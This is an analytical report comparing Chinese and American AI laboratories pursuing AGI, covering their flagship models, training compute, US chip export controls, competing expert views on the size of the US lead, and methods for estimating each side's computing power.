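# China's AGI research efforts compared with Silicon Valley's: scale, approach and organisation

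## The laboratories being compared and the terms the comparison needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. About a dozen large companies are working towards it, nearly all of them American or Chinese. "Silicon Valley" is a loose label for the American side. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google are based around San Francisco Bay, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The Chinese companies work mainly from Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Both groups build large language models, which learn patterns from enormous amounts of text, code and images and can then write, program, answer questions and operate other software. The groups differ in their funding, organisation and willingness to give models away. They also differ in the chips they can buy, because the United States restricts sales of advanced AI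 chips to China. Specialists disagree about how far behind the Chinese companies are and whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

Definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. DeepSeek (2026) describes itself as "focused on building world-leading general artificial intelligence" but leaves the term undefined. Zhu Wenjia, who leads work on the later stages of model training at ByteDance, said in December 2026 that AGI is still in its prologue, and that taking shortcuts now could make it hard to get near the upper limit of intelligence (王, 2026). None of these statements provides a test for whether a given system is AGI. Most comparisons of the two countries therefore look at frontier models, the most capable general models at a given date.

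### Who is in the comparison

A model consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter it. A closed model stays on servers controlled by the developer or its cloud partners. Customers use it through an app or an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to the model and is billed by use.

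| Laboratory | Parent or owner | Founded | Flagship, December 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer | 2023 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Open |
| ByteDance Seed | ByteDance | 2023 | Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | Closed |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 2023 (first model) | Qwen4-Max | Closed; predecessor open |
| Moonshot AI | Independent; Alibaba is an investor | 2023 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Unconfirmed; earlier Kimi models open |
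| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Independent, listed in Hong Kong | 2019 | GLM-5.4 | Release promised |
| MiniMax | Independent, listed in Hong Kong | 2021 | M3.1-Flash-Preview (latest known) | Unconfirmed; earlier models open |
| Tencent Hunyuan | Tencent | 2023 (first model) | Hy4 | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI | Independent, under a non-profit foundation | 2015 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed |
| Anthropic | Independent, listed in the United States | 2021 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed |
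| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | 2010 | Gemini 4 | Closed |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | 2025 (Meta's first AI laboratory: 2013) | Muse Wonder Full | Closed |
| xAI | SpaceX | 2023 | Grok series | Closed; some older versions open |

DeepSeek's flagship, V4.1-Flash, is the smallest model in a new family, but DeepSeek reports better results from it than from V4-Pro. In September 2026, DeepSeek began sending all V4-Pro requests to Flash until a V4.1-Pro is ready. DeepSeek's list of releases (DeepSeek, 2026) also records an update to Flash on 17 October. Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts…* that the weights are free to download and to use commercially.

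Alibaba, by contrast, released Qwen4-Max in November without open weights. It had first published the weights of a Max model only in August 2026, with Qwen3.8-Max, the model before Qwen4-Max, according to a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) therefore overstates the change when it contrasts Qwen4-Max with earlier, open flagships. Alibaba still plans to release the weights of the smaller Qwen4 models.

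Zhipu released GLM-5.4 a week after Qwen4-Max, first to subscribers to its coding service (TechNode, *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context*, 2026). The company plans to publish the weights "responsibly" and has announced that a much larger model will follow, according to a brief report from the Shanghai business outlet Yicai (第一财经, *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放*, 2026).

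ByteDance is the most closed of the Chinese companies. It sells Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro through its cloud business, Volcano Engine, which launched the model in June 2026 along with a rolling version that it updates two to four times a month (张, *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线*). The best model a customer can rent in December may well be better than the one in the table. Chinese press reports from August, in DoNews' headline list *字节Seed*, describe ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, as committed to proprietary models and mention talks about training one with more than five trillion parameters.

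The evidence is weaker for three of the other flagships. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) names Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot's model in mid-November. The MiniMax entry rests on a headline in Yicai's daily round-up of 28 September, and the words "Flash" and "Preview" suggest a lighter model, so MiniMax may sell a stronger one. Tencent's Hy4 appears in the round-up of 4 November, among the related stories under 第一财经's *火山引擎推出新一代豆包语音合成模型Seed TTS 3.0* (2026).

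The Chinese field is larger than these seven. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares three newcomers from other industries, the games company miHoYo, the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan, to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash building language models from scratch. Baidu and Ant Group also release models, and several state-backed institutes do related research.

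### How a large model is made, and why each step uses chips

Compute is the computing power available to train, test and run models. Nearly all of it comes from specialised chips that carry out thousands of multiplications at once, because the work consists of multiplying very large tables of numbers.

Pre-training comes first. The developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), the model predicts each next token, and an algorithm nudges the parameters so that the right token becomes slightly more likely. A standard approximation for the arithmetic is

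C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters at work on each token and D the number of tokens. The six breaks down into about two operations per parameter to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out the correction.

Alibaba's Qwen4-Max illustrates the scale of computation involved in training. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, so only 71 billion are active at a time. Training it on 30 trillion tokens, a figure assumed for this calculation, would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at a realistic 40 per cent of its rated speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10,000 of them would need about 37 days for one successful run. Developers also use compute for small trials, failed runs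 and ideas that don't work.

The mixture-of-experts design reduces arithmetic but not memory use. All 2.4 trillion parameters must be held in memory, and at one byte each they would fill 30 H100s with 80 gigabytes apiece, leaving no room for the memory needed to process text. The total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to what a model costs to run. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters but uses 8 billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. GLM-5.4 is even harder to compare because its looped design passes text through the same layers more than once, getting more work out of each parameter. Zhipu claims that its ability is on a level with that of models with two to three trillion parameters, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026).

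A pre-trained model is good at continuing text but much less reliable at finishing a task. Reinforcement learning makes it more reliable. The model attempts a problem many times, each attempt is scored by a second model or by an automatic check of whether the program runs or the answer is right, and training shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. This requires chips to generate all the attempts, including the many that fail, as well as to train the model on them. DeepSeek credits the results of V4.1-Flash partly to using reinforcement learning on a larger scale than before.

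Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can replace some of that search. The stronger model's owner has already paid to find good answers, and the weaker model learns to imitate them. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but the practice becomes contentious when the stronger model belongs to a competitor. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling its Claude models.

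After training, the developer has to run the model for its users, which is called inference. Each token takes only about 2 × N operations, a third of the number needed in training, but inference continues for as long as people use the model. Volcano Engine says that by June 2026 its Doubao models were handling more than 180 trillion tokens a day, more than ten times the figure a year earlier. In July, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions after requests for Kimi K3 took it close to the limit of its computing power, according to a headline carried beside DoNews' *字节跳动发布Seed Audio 1.0音频创作模型*. DeepSeek charges twice as much at peak hours as off-peak, to spread demand. Chips being used for inference aren't available to train the next model, so a company with few chips has to choose between serving its customers and doing research.

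Developers and outside testers compare the finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Developers choose which benchmarks to publish, and a claim to have beaten a rival often rests on a few of them. For example, in Alibaba's launch material, Qwen4-Max came first on four of sixteen benchmarks.

### From the first chip controls to December 2026

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first product of its kind to reach a mass audience, on 30 November. Five of the seven Chinese programmes in the table date from 2023, at least under their present names, so they have worked under export controls for their whole existence.

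On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time, and anyone could download it. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day, as investors asked whether good models needed so many chips. R1 is still the usual starting point for arguments about Chinese AI, although DeepSeek has since replaced it several times, most substantially with V4, released in preview on 24 April 2026.

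Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused the next shock, in July 2026. Axios wrote that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, and pointed to tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) in which it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Arena, which ran the tests, ranks models largely by asking people which of two outputs they prefer. The win is a real achievement, but one kind of programming is too little to support a conclusion about the whole frontier.

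New models have come quickly since then: Qwen3.8-Max in August, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in September, Qwen4-Max on 16 November and GLM-5.4 a week later. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also came out in November. *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), from China's state news agency 新华社 (Xinhua), describes competition that month as shifting from model size to the cost of use. Its main Chinese example is Qwen4-Max, which cost about 60 per cent less per task on average than the previous model. The drop, from $4.43 to $1.67, was measured on an office-work benchmark that Alibaba built and ran itself. In early December the strongest public models are still American, though the size of their lead depends on who measures it and how.

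### Why outsiders have to estimate

Few laboratories on either side publish how many chips they use, how many researchers they employ or what a model cost them. The Chinese laboratories disclose more about the models themselves. DeepSeek issues technical reports with its weights, and Alibaba gives the parameter count even for the closed Qwen4-Max, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the size of their flagship models. Outsiders can therefore examine the design of a Chinese model while knowing little about the company's resources, but the American companies keep their models' designs secret too.

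Published figures also need careful reading. The best known is DeepSeek's statement that training V3, the model underneath R1, took 2.8 million chip-hours and cost $5.6 million. DeepSeek calculated the cost by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and said explicitly that it excluded earlier research and experiments. Many commentators still reported it as the full cost of developing the model, and some said it was what the whole company had cost to build.

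So analysts rely on indirect evidence from chip sales, the electricity supply of data centres, job advertisements, leaks and company filings. They have to make assumptions to draw conclusions about a laboratory from any of these. Sales figures, for example, show how many chips a company could be using, but analysts then have to guess how many are running and how many of those serve customers.

Stock-market listings should reduce some of the guesswork about the laboratories' finances. Zhipu and MiniMax have had to publish accounts since they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Anthropic now has to do the same in the United States. DeepSeek has reportedly hired underwriters for a listing in Shanghai, and Moonshot is considering listing in both Hong Kong and Shanghai, according to Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*. A prospectus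 from either company would include audited figures for its spending. The laboratories inside ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Google and Meta have no separate accounts to publish, and their costs are combined with those of their parent companies.

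## Three views of where China stands

Most specialists accept that the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. They disagree about why, how long the lead will last and how much it matters. Some think the lead is substantial and depends on compute, so it should grow if the United States keeps advanced chips out of China. Others think Chinese laboratories are only months behind and will stay that close, because methods spread quickly and many capable companies are competing. A third group thinks China is mostly pursuing other goals, and that comparing the best models leaves out much of what its companies are doing.

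### The American lead rests on compute

The main advocates of this view are Anthropic, researchers at the Institute for Progress (a Washington think tank) and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers with more compute can build better models.
2. The United States and its allies make far more AI chips than China, and better ones, and the difference is growing.
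3. Compute also buys better methods, because researchers find them by running experiments, so an early advantage compounds.
4. Chinese laboratories have stayed close by getting round the controls, using smuggled or rented American chips and distilling American models.
5. If the United States closes those routes, its lead will therefore grow.

McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) gives the most detailed support for the second step. American and allied rules stop Chinese chipmakers from buying the most advanced manufacturing equipment, so SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, can't get beyond a generation of technology that Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. Huawei, which designs China's best AI chips, planned chips for 2026 with less processing power than the one it was already selling. McGuire multiplied the performance of each company's chips by the number it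 was likely to make. Even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, double McGuire's central estimates, their total processing power would be about 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

McGuire also writes that China equals or surpasses the United States in everything else that matters: data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. Adamson, Khan and colleagues draw much the same contrast in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, written for the Institute for Progress. All of them rate Chinese laboratories highly, and they defend the controls because they think little else would hold those laboratories back. The Institute for Progress estimated that if Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip designed for China, Chinese companies could build supercomputers as powerful as American ones at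 about 20 per cent more cost.

This view has some support from the Chinese side too. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, points out that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described shortages of compute.

The claim that the advantage compounds is newer and depends on AI systems doing more of the research. In the past, a company with nine times as many chips as its rival did not have nine times as many good researchers, so much of the extra hardware went into larger training runs. If AI systems can do research, the same company can run many more of them in parallel than its rival, along with the experiments they propose. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, estimates the American advantage in compute at about nine to one and argues that it will turn increasingly into research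 speed. Parrack concludes that the United States has room to slow frontier development, since its real advantage is its chips and not a few months of progress.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, puts all five steps together and draws a more urgent conclusion. Anthropic expects "transformative" AI, roughly a data centre full of geniuses, to have arrived by 2028. It fears that the Chinese government would use such systems to automate repression, which has always needed large numbers of human enforcers, and to strengthen its armed forces. It also argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper safety work. The paper then describes two versions of 2028:

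- **A commanding American lead.** Washington has cut down smuggling, closed off Chinese access to controlled chips in foreign data centres and made distillation harder. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When American companies reach a major new capability in 2028, China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for it.
- **A close race.** Washington has left the loopholes open and loosened its chip controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the government has put them to work in the economy and the armed forces more quickly than the United States has. Huawei and Alibaba data centres are common abroad, especially in poorer countries, and sell access to cheaper models that are good enough for most purposes.

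The close race looks a lot like the present. Anthropic estimates that American models are now only "at least several months" ahead, so its bad outcome is mostly today's gap continuing into a period when the models matter more. The announcement that accompanied the paper warned of China "even overtaking America", but in the scenario itself Chinese models are still slightly less capable.

The paper has no scenario in which Washington closes the loopholes and Chinese laboratories keep up anyway. This is a serious omission, because people who disagree with Anthropic expect that outcome. It also makes the argument hard to test at the moment, since a wide gap would suggest that the controls work, while a narrow one could be attributed to leaks. Only a period of strict enforcement would show whether a narrow gap was due to leaks or to ineffective controls.

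Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies for customers and would benefit from the rules it recommends, which would leave them with fewer chips and less access to Claude. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic was still lobbying for tighter controls in July, when it said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation. McGuire and Saif Khan, one of the Institute for Progress authors, don't sell models, but both worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, which introduced the chip controls of 2022. Their background is a reason to look closely at their assumptions about production, but not to dismiss their conclusion, because their figures rest largely on companies' published plans and can be checked.

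### Chinese laboratories are close and will stay close

Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China who now runs the Chinese company 01.AI, is the best-known advocate of this view. Mehran Gul has made a related argument about the number of Chinese competitors, and analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, have provided some of the evidence. Put together, the case is:

1. Good methods spread, especially among companies that publish their models.
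2. Engineers who are short of chips learn to get more out of each one.
3. Many Chinese companies are competing, so the country's position doesn't depend on any one of them.
4. Some Chinese company will therefore always be within months of the frontier, and a cheap model of that quality is enough for most customers.

In a Bloomberg interview, Lee compares the Chinese companies to a study group of smart children, in which "A learns from B, B learns from C" because they release their models openly (*Kai-Fu Lee on China-US AI Race*, transcribed by mvark, 2025). In his account, American companies keep their methods to themselves because each hopes to reach AGI first and take the whole market. If he is right, a Chinese laboratory starts each project with its domestic competitors' best ideas, while an American one has to rediscover more of its competitors' ideas or hire people who know them.

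Lee's main example of efficiency is DeepSeek, which he thinks may have only 1 to 3 per cent of its American rivals' computing power yet gets nearly comparable results. He said this in another Bloomberg interview, summarised by 凤凰AI研究院 (2026) in *李开复：中国AI将赢得全球覆盖战*. The percentage is a guess, and the comparison leaves out any help DeepSeek got from American models.

In the same interview Lee compared OpenAI and Anthropic to Apple, which makes the best phone but keeps it closed and expensive. He compared the Chinese companies to Google with Android, because they make something almost as good, sell it cheaply and win more of the market. He expects people in developing countries who can't afford an iPhone to use Chinese AI, which he says offers the best quality of six months ago at a third of the price.

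The Android analogy is helpful but leaves out the cost of running a model. Once Google had written Android, another copy cost almost nothing. Every answer from a language model uses chips, which Chinese companies are short of. Open weights partly solve this problem, because customers can run the model on hardware that the Chinese company doesn't have to provide.

Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6 per cent on leading benchmarks in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, as reported in TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. The analyst Robert Lea thought it important that the improvement came from two companies, Zhipu and Moonshot, and called Zhipu's success "not a one-off". This supports the claim that China has several strong laboratories. But the difference in scores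 doesn't show how far behind Chinese models are in time, and one month's change may reflect little more than which models came out. Bloomberg Intelligence was cautious about the future and left open whether the lean Chinese approach or the compute-heavy American one would do better.

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which doesn't sell AI models, went further in April, writing that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quoted this finding and called for a stronger American response, so people who think the controls are pointless aren't the only ones who cite evidence that China is close.

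*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) focuses on the structure of the industry. Gul describes the American frontier as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but counts dozens of Chinese companies that make competitive models, and names fifteen. Two of the newcomers from other industries have risen quickly. Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent models. Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it had trained entirely on Chinese chips, in June 2026 and reached OpenRouter's top three the same month.

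Gul concludes from this that there is "no single point of failure", because China can stay at the frontier even if one or two companies fail badly. Gul also expects foreigners to keep being surprised, since the next strong model may come from a company nobody was watching. Gul doubts that any one Chinese company will beat the American leaders on everything, but different companies may lead in different areas, as ByteDance has in video generation with Seedance.

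This view has some problems. OpenRouter's rankings measure how much customers use a model, which depends heavily on price, so a cheap model can rank high without being among the most capable. Leading in separate areas is also less useful if the goal is a single general system, because having the best video model does little for a company whose programming model is behind. And if chips are scarce, dividing them among fifteen companies leaves none able to run the largest experiments.

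Lee's own business decisions also fit poorly with Gul's account. His company, 01.AI, used to train foundation models (the large general models that products run on) but has stopped trying to compete with OpenAI. Lee told the Chinese business site Huxiu that foundation models are a war of resources in which the industry is bound to consolidate (宋, 2026, *对话李开复*). Lee and Gul could both be right if the start-ups drop out and are replaced by large companies such as Xiaomi and Meituan, which can pay for models out of other businesses.

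Lee has a stake in this too. 01.AI sells AI systems to companies and governments outside the United States, and it benefits if customers believe they don't need the best American models. Its contracts for 2026 had reached 1.5 billion yuan by June, three times the total for 2025, and it is preparing for a stock-market listing in 2027. But Lee makes concessions that a pure salesman would avoid. In an interview reported in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he put the Chinese models six to twelve months behind and said that doubts about China's ability to make breakthroughs were "valid" because the United States is "way ahead on that".

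If most breakthroughs happen in America, Chinese laboratories stay close by following American work, so how close they stay depends on how quickly American ideas reach them.

### China is mostly pursuing other goals

Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution in Washington, thinks that Americans are too preoccupied with who reaches AGI first. The argument in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, from 2026, is:

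1. Most Chinese companies and officials talk less than Americans do about AGI as a turning point in history.
2. A shortage of chips and money, together with government policy, pushes them towards efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products.
3. They are making rapid progress in all of these.
4. The best American model is therefore a poor measure of how the two countries compare, and the United States may be spending its money on the wrong race.

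Chan cites mixture-of-experts designs and ways of storing parameters with fewer digits as examples of efficiency. The evidence for adoption is that developers have downloaded Chinese models more often than American ones from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Airbnb, an American company, also relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer-service software. Physical applications include robotaxis, delivery drones, humanoid robots and phones with assistants that can operate other apps. China can make these devices cheaply and at scale because it already manufactures most of the parts for related products.

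In a 2026 report, JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting that the most capable models will bring a strategic advantage nobody can overcome, and China as betting that how widely people use AI and how deeply companies build it into physical systems will matter more. Lee partly agrees, telling *Fortune* that "Chinese companies are born to make money" and describing winning the race to AGI as a lesser concern.

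Chan has no AI company to promote, but the argument's main weakness is that its categories overlap with the race to AGI. Efficiency helps a laboratory build a better general model with the chips it has, and Chan calls it one way to bridge the compute gap. Physical integration may also be a route to AGI, since some Chinese researchers think combining models with robots is a better way to reach it than improving models alone. Only adoption is clearly a separate goal, and American companies want that too.

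Chan also names exceptions, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who both talk about AGI. Their companies make two of the most important Chinese model families, so Chan's description fits the Chinese economy and government better than it fits the top laboratories.

It's also unclear how much of the Chinese approach is a choice, according to *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. The evidence so far suggests that it is more of a choice for the state than for the companies. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, a much better chip than China could make, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. McGuire had thought Beijing's earlier refusal of a weaker chip, the H20, was almost certainly a tactic to get better ones, but the limits suggest that the government really will give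 up some computing power now for independence later. Alibaba and ByteDance, however, have been training their best models on American chips in South-East Asia, according to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cites. If they go to that much trouble, they probably want more compute and would use it at the frontier.

### Dan Wang on lawyers and engineers

Dan Wang accepts most of what the advocates of compute say about models, but asks which country's system is better suited to a long contest. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November 2026, he calls the United States a "lawyerly society" and China an "engineering state". American lawyers protect inventions and fortunes, which encourages people to start companies, while the Chinese state can concentrate resources on building things.

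Wang estimates that American models are six to nine months ahead and that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China. American laboratories also earn more and attract researchers from China with higher pay and more chips. But China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States. It also has more researchers and a public that is much more optimistic about AI.

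Wang used to think this favoured China in the long run. He saw compute as China's one great constraint. If China solved that, by making better chips or persuading Washington to sell them, he thought it would have almost every other advantage. This is very close to McGuire's account of what the controls are holding back.

Wang has since become more doubtful about China, for several reasons. The gap in compute is still widening, and Wang thinks Chinese chips will take at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. Beijing makes the shortage worse by pressing laboratories to buy domestic chips. The heads of those laboratories also know what happened to Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, after regulators cracked down on his businesses in 2020. The Chinese economy is weak, with high unemployment and low consumption.

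The points about chips are the strongest, because they affect the laboratories directly. A weak economy matters less to a company like ByteDance, which has large revenues, than to a start-up looking for customers and investors. The effect of fear of the state is harder to judge, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all produced their best models after the crackdown on Ma. But Wang adds that the Chinese government can itself be an obstacle to Chinese laboratories, a point that arguments about compute tend to leave out.

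### Where the views fit together

Advocates of these positions give similar estimates of the present US lead. Lee says six to twelve months, Wang six to nine, and Anthropic at least several. Chan, in written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, said "several months or more". They use different measures, or specify none, but none of them thinks that China is ahead or that it is several years behind.

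Chan also accepts much of the argument about compute. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to AGI mattered. Anthropic, in turn, considers model capability the most important part of the competition but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by using them faster and more widely at home and selling them cheaply abroad.

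The American lead in chips could even help Chinese models spread. Cloud companies and their customers can run open-weight models themselves, and much of the hardware available for this is American. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind the American advantage therefore gives Chinese developers a platform. McGuire and Lee could both be right, since McGuire's case concerns who makes the chips and Lee's concerns whose models many people end up using.

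The main disagreement is between Anthropic and Lee over why China is close. If Chinese laboratories depend mainly on American chips and model outputs, Washington can set them back by cutting off both. Setting them back would be much harder if they depend mainly on their own engineering and on learning from each other.

### What would settle the disagreement

Several questions of fact separate the three views.

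- **Does China need as much compute as the United States, or only enough?** CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from another Washington think tank, compares compute to nuclear deterrence, where a country doesn't need parity to be a serious power. On its now dated figures, China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs. But it also expected a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if trends continued, so "enough" keeps getting larger.
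- **How much does distillation contribute?** Anthropic thinks it is one of the two main reasons Chinese models are close. Chan thinks it is probably only part of the explanation, because distillation has limits and Chinese laboratories have published real innovations of their own.
- **Does extra compute now produce faster research?** If it does, the American lead should grow even without new controls. Parrack considers some ways this could fail, including the possibility that China pools its chips while American companies keep theirs separate.
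- **What would Chinese companies do with more chips?** They might train larger general models, or they might serve more customers and put AI into more products.

The views also lead to different predictions. Only Anthropic gives a date and a number for its forecast, so the other entries in the table are what the arguments seem to imply.

| View | If the US strictly enforces controls on chips and distillation | If Chinese companies get many more American chips | What would count against it |
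|---|---|---|---|
| The lead rests on compute | The lag grows to 12–24 months by 2028 | The lag shrinks and may disappear | The lag stays the same through years of strict enforcement |
| Chinese laboratories will stay close | The lag stays within about a year | The lag shrinks, and Chinese models spread faster | All the leading Chinese companies fall steadily further behind |
| China has other goals | The lag may grow, but adoption and robotics keep advancing | Much of the extra compute goes to users and industry | Most of the extra compute goes into the race for the best general model |

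American policy may not provide a clean test of these views. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, says Washington could make deals with China or enforce the controls robustly, but considers a middle path more likely than either. There are already warnings, such as in Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), that the controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A nine-month lag would fit Anthropic's argument if the lag had been shorter before, but it is also in the middle of the range Lee already gives, so it would do little to show which view is right.

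## How much computing power each side has, and how outsiders count it

Dan Wang, writing for Freedom Frequency, puts the American advantage in compute at about seven to one, and Parrack puts it at nine to one. Pilz and Khan published a newer and more detailed count, which compares developers as well as countries, in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (December 2026). They expect the top five American developers to have an average of 1.37 million B300-equivalents each by the end of 2026 (the B300 is Nvidia's top chip), and the top five Chinese developers 130,000. That ratio is about ten to one, with an 80 per cent interval of 6 to 18.

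Computing power varies widely among the five Chinese developers. ByteDance Seed has about 350,000 B300-equivalents, more than the other four put together, while DeepSeek has about 35,000. ByteDance has roughly a quarter as much compute as the average American leader, and DeepSeek has less than 3 per cent as much. Kai-Fu Lee's guess that DeepSeek works with 1 to 3 per cent of its rivals' compute is close to this estimate. The four developers other than ByteDance average about 75,000, and the American leaders average about 18 times that.

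### From chip shipments to a ratio

Analysts usually start with the number of chips each manufacturer makes. Nvidia publishes its revenue but not how many of each chip it sells, so analysts estimate the number from prices or from supplies of parts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which every leading AI chip needs. HBM sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data. Epoch estimates how much HBM the world makes, assumes that Nvidia gets 52 per cent of it in 2026, and calculates that this would supply 5.9 million Nvidia chips. Using a similar method, it estimates 1.5 million for Huawei.

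A Huawei chip does much less work than a new Nvidia chip, so the next step is to convert both into a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines one H100-equivalent as 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, the rated speed of Nvidia's H100. On that measure a B300 counts as about 2.3 H100s. American export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number:

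TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

- H100: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800
- B300: 13,500 × 4 = 54,000
- Huawei Ascend 950: 2,000 × 4 = 8,000

Newer chips are especially fast with 4-bit numbers, and TPP includes that speed. By TPP, a B300 is worth about 3.4 H100s, compared with 2.3 when the 4-bit speed is left out. Converting an estimate from H100-equivalents to B300-equivalents therefore gives a result about 50% higher with the second ratio than with the first.

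Analysts then have to work out who is using the chips. This is harder than finding out who owns them, because companies can rent chips. OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch starts from the electrical capacity OpenAI has disclosed, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 gigawatts a year later. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 0.6 gigawatts could run roughly 430,000 of them.

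Each of these steps adds uncertainty. In its smuggling study, Epoch gives every uncertain input a range, has a computer repeatedly pick a value from each range, and reports the median and spread of the results. Errors in such a calculation tend to multiply, so it helps to read the results in multiples. Pilz and Khan's interval of 6 to 18 is nearly even around their estimate of 10 when read this way, since the true ratio could be about 1.7 times smaller or 1.8 times larger.

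All these figures describe what the chips could do in theory. A laboratory gets less computing from them if its software is poor or if the chips spend time waiting for data from each other.

### Why the same report also gives 11, 8.1 and 6.2 to 1

Pilz and Khan count the chips in each country and find an American lead of 11 to 1. This count leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere. When they count by the nationality of the user instead, the ratio falls to 8.1 to 1. If the American total were the same in both counts, renting abroad would add about 36 per cent to the computing power inside China.

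Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read from its memory, gives the lowest ratio, 6.2 to 1. Bandwidth matters most when a model is generating an answer, because the chip has to keep reading the model's parameters from memory. American controls have restricted processing speed more tightly than bandwidth, so China has many chips with slow processors and fast memory.

The count of Nvidia's H20 chips in H100-equivalents depends heavily on whether it is based on processing speed or memory bandwidth. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with earlier export rules, and it has about 15 per cent of an H100's processing speed but nearly 20 per cent more bandwidth. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before Washington restricted sales in April 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts them as 220,000 H100-equivalents based on processing speed, which implies about 1.5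 million chips. Based on bandwidth, they would count as nearly 1.8 million H100s, eight times as many.

Other published ratios are far higher because they compare what the two sides make or acquire in a year:

| What the ratio compares | US to China | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Average compute of the top five developers, end of 2026 | 10 to 1 | Pilz and Khan |
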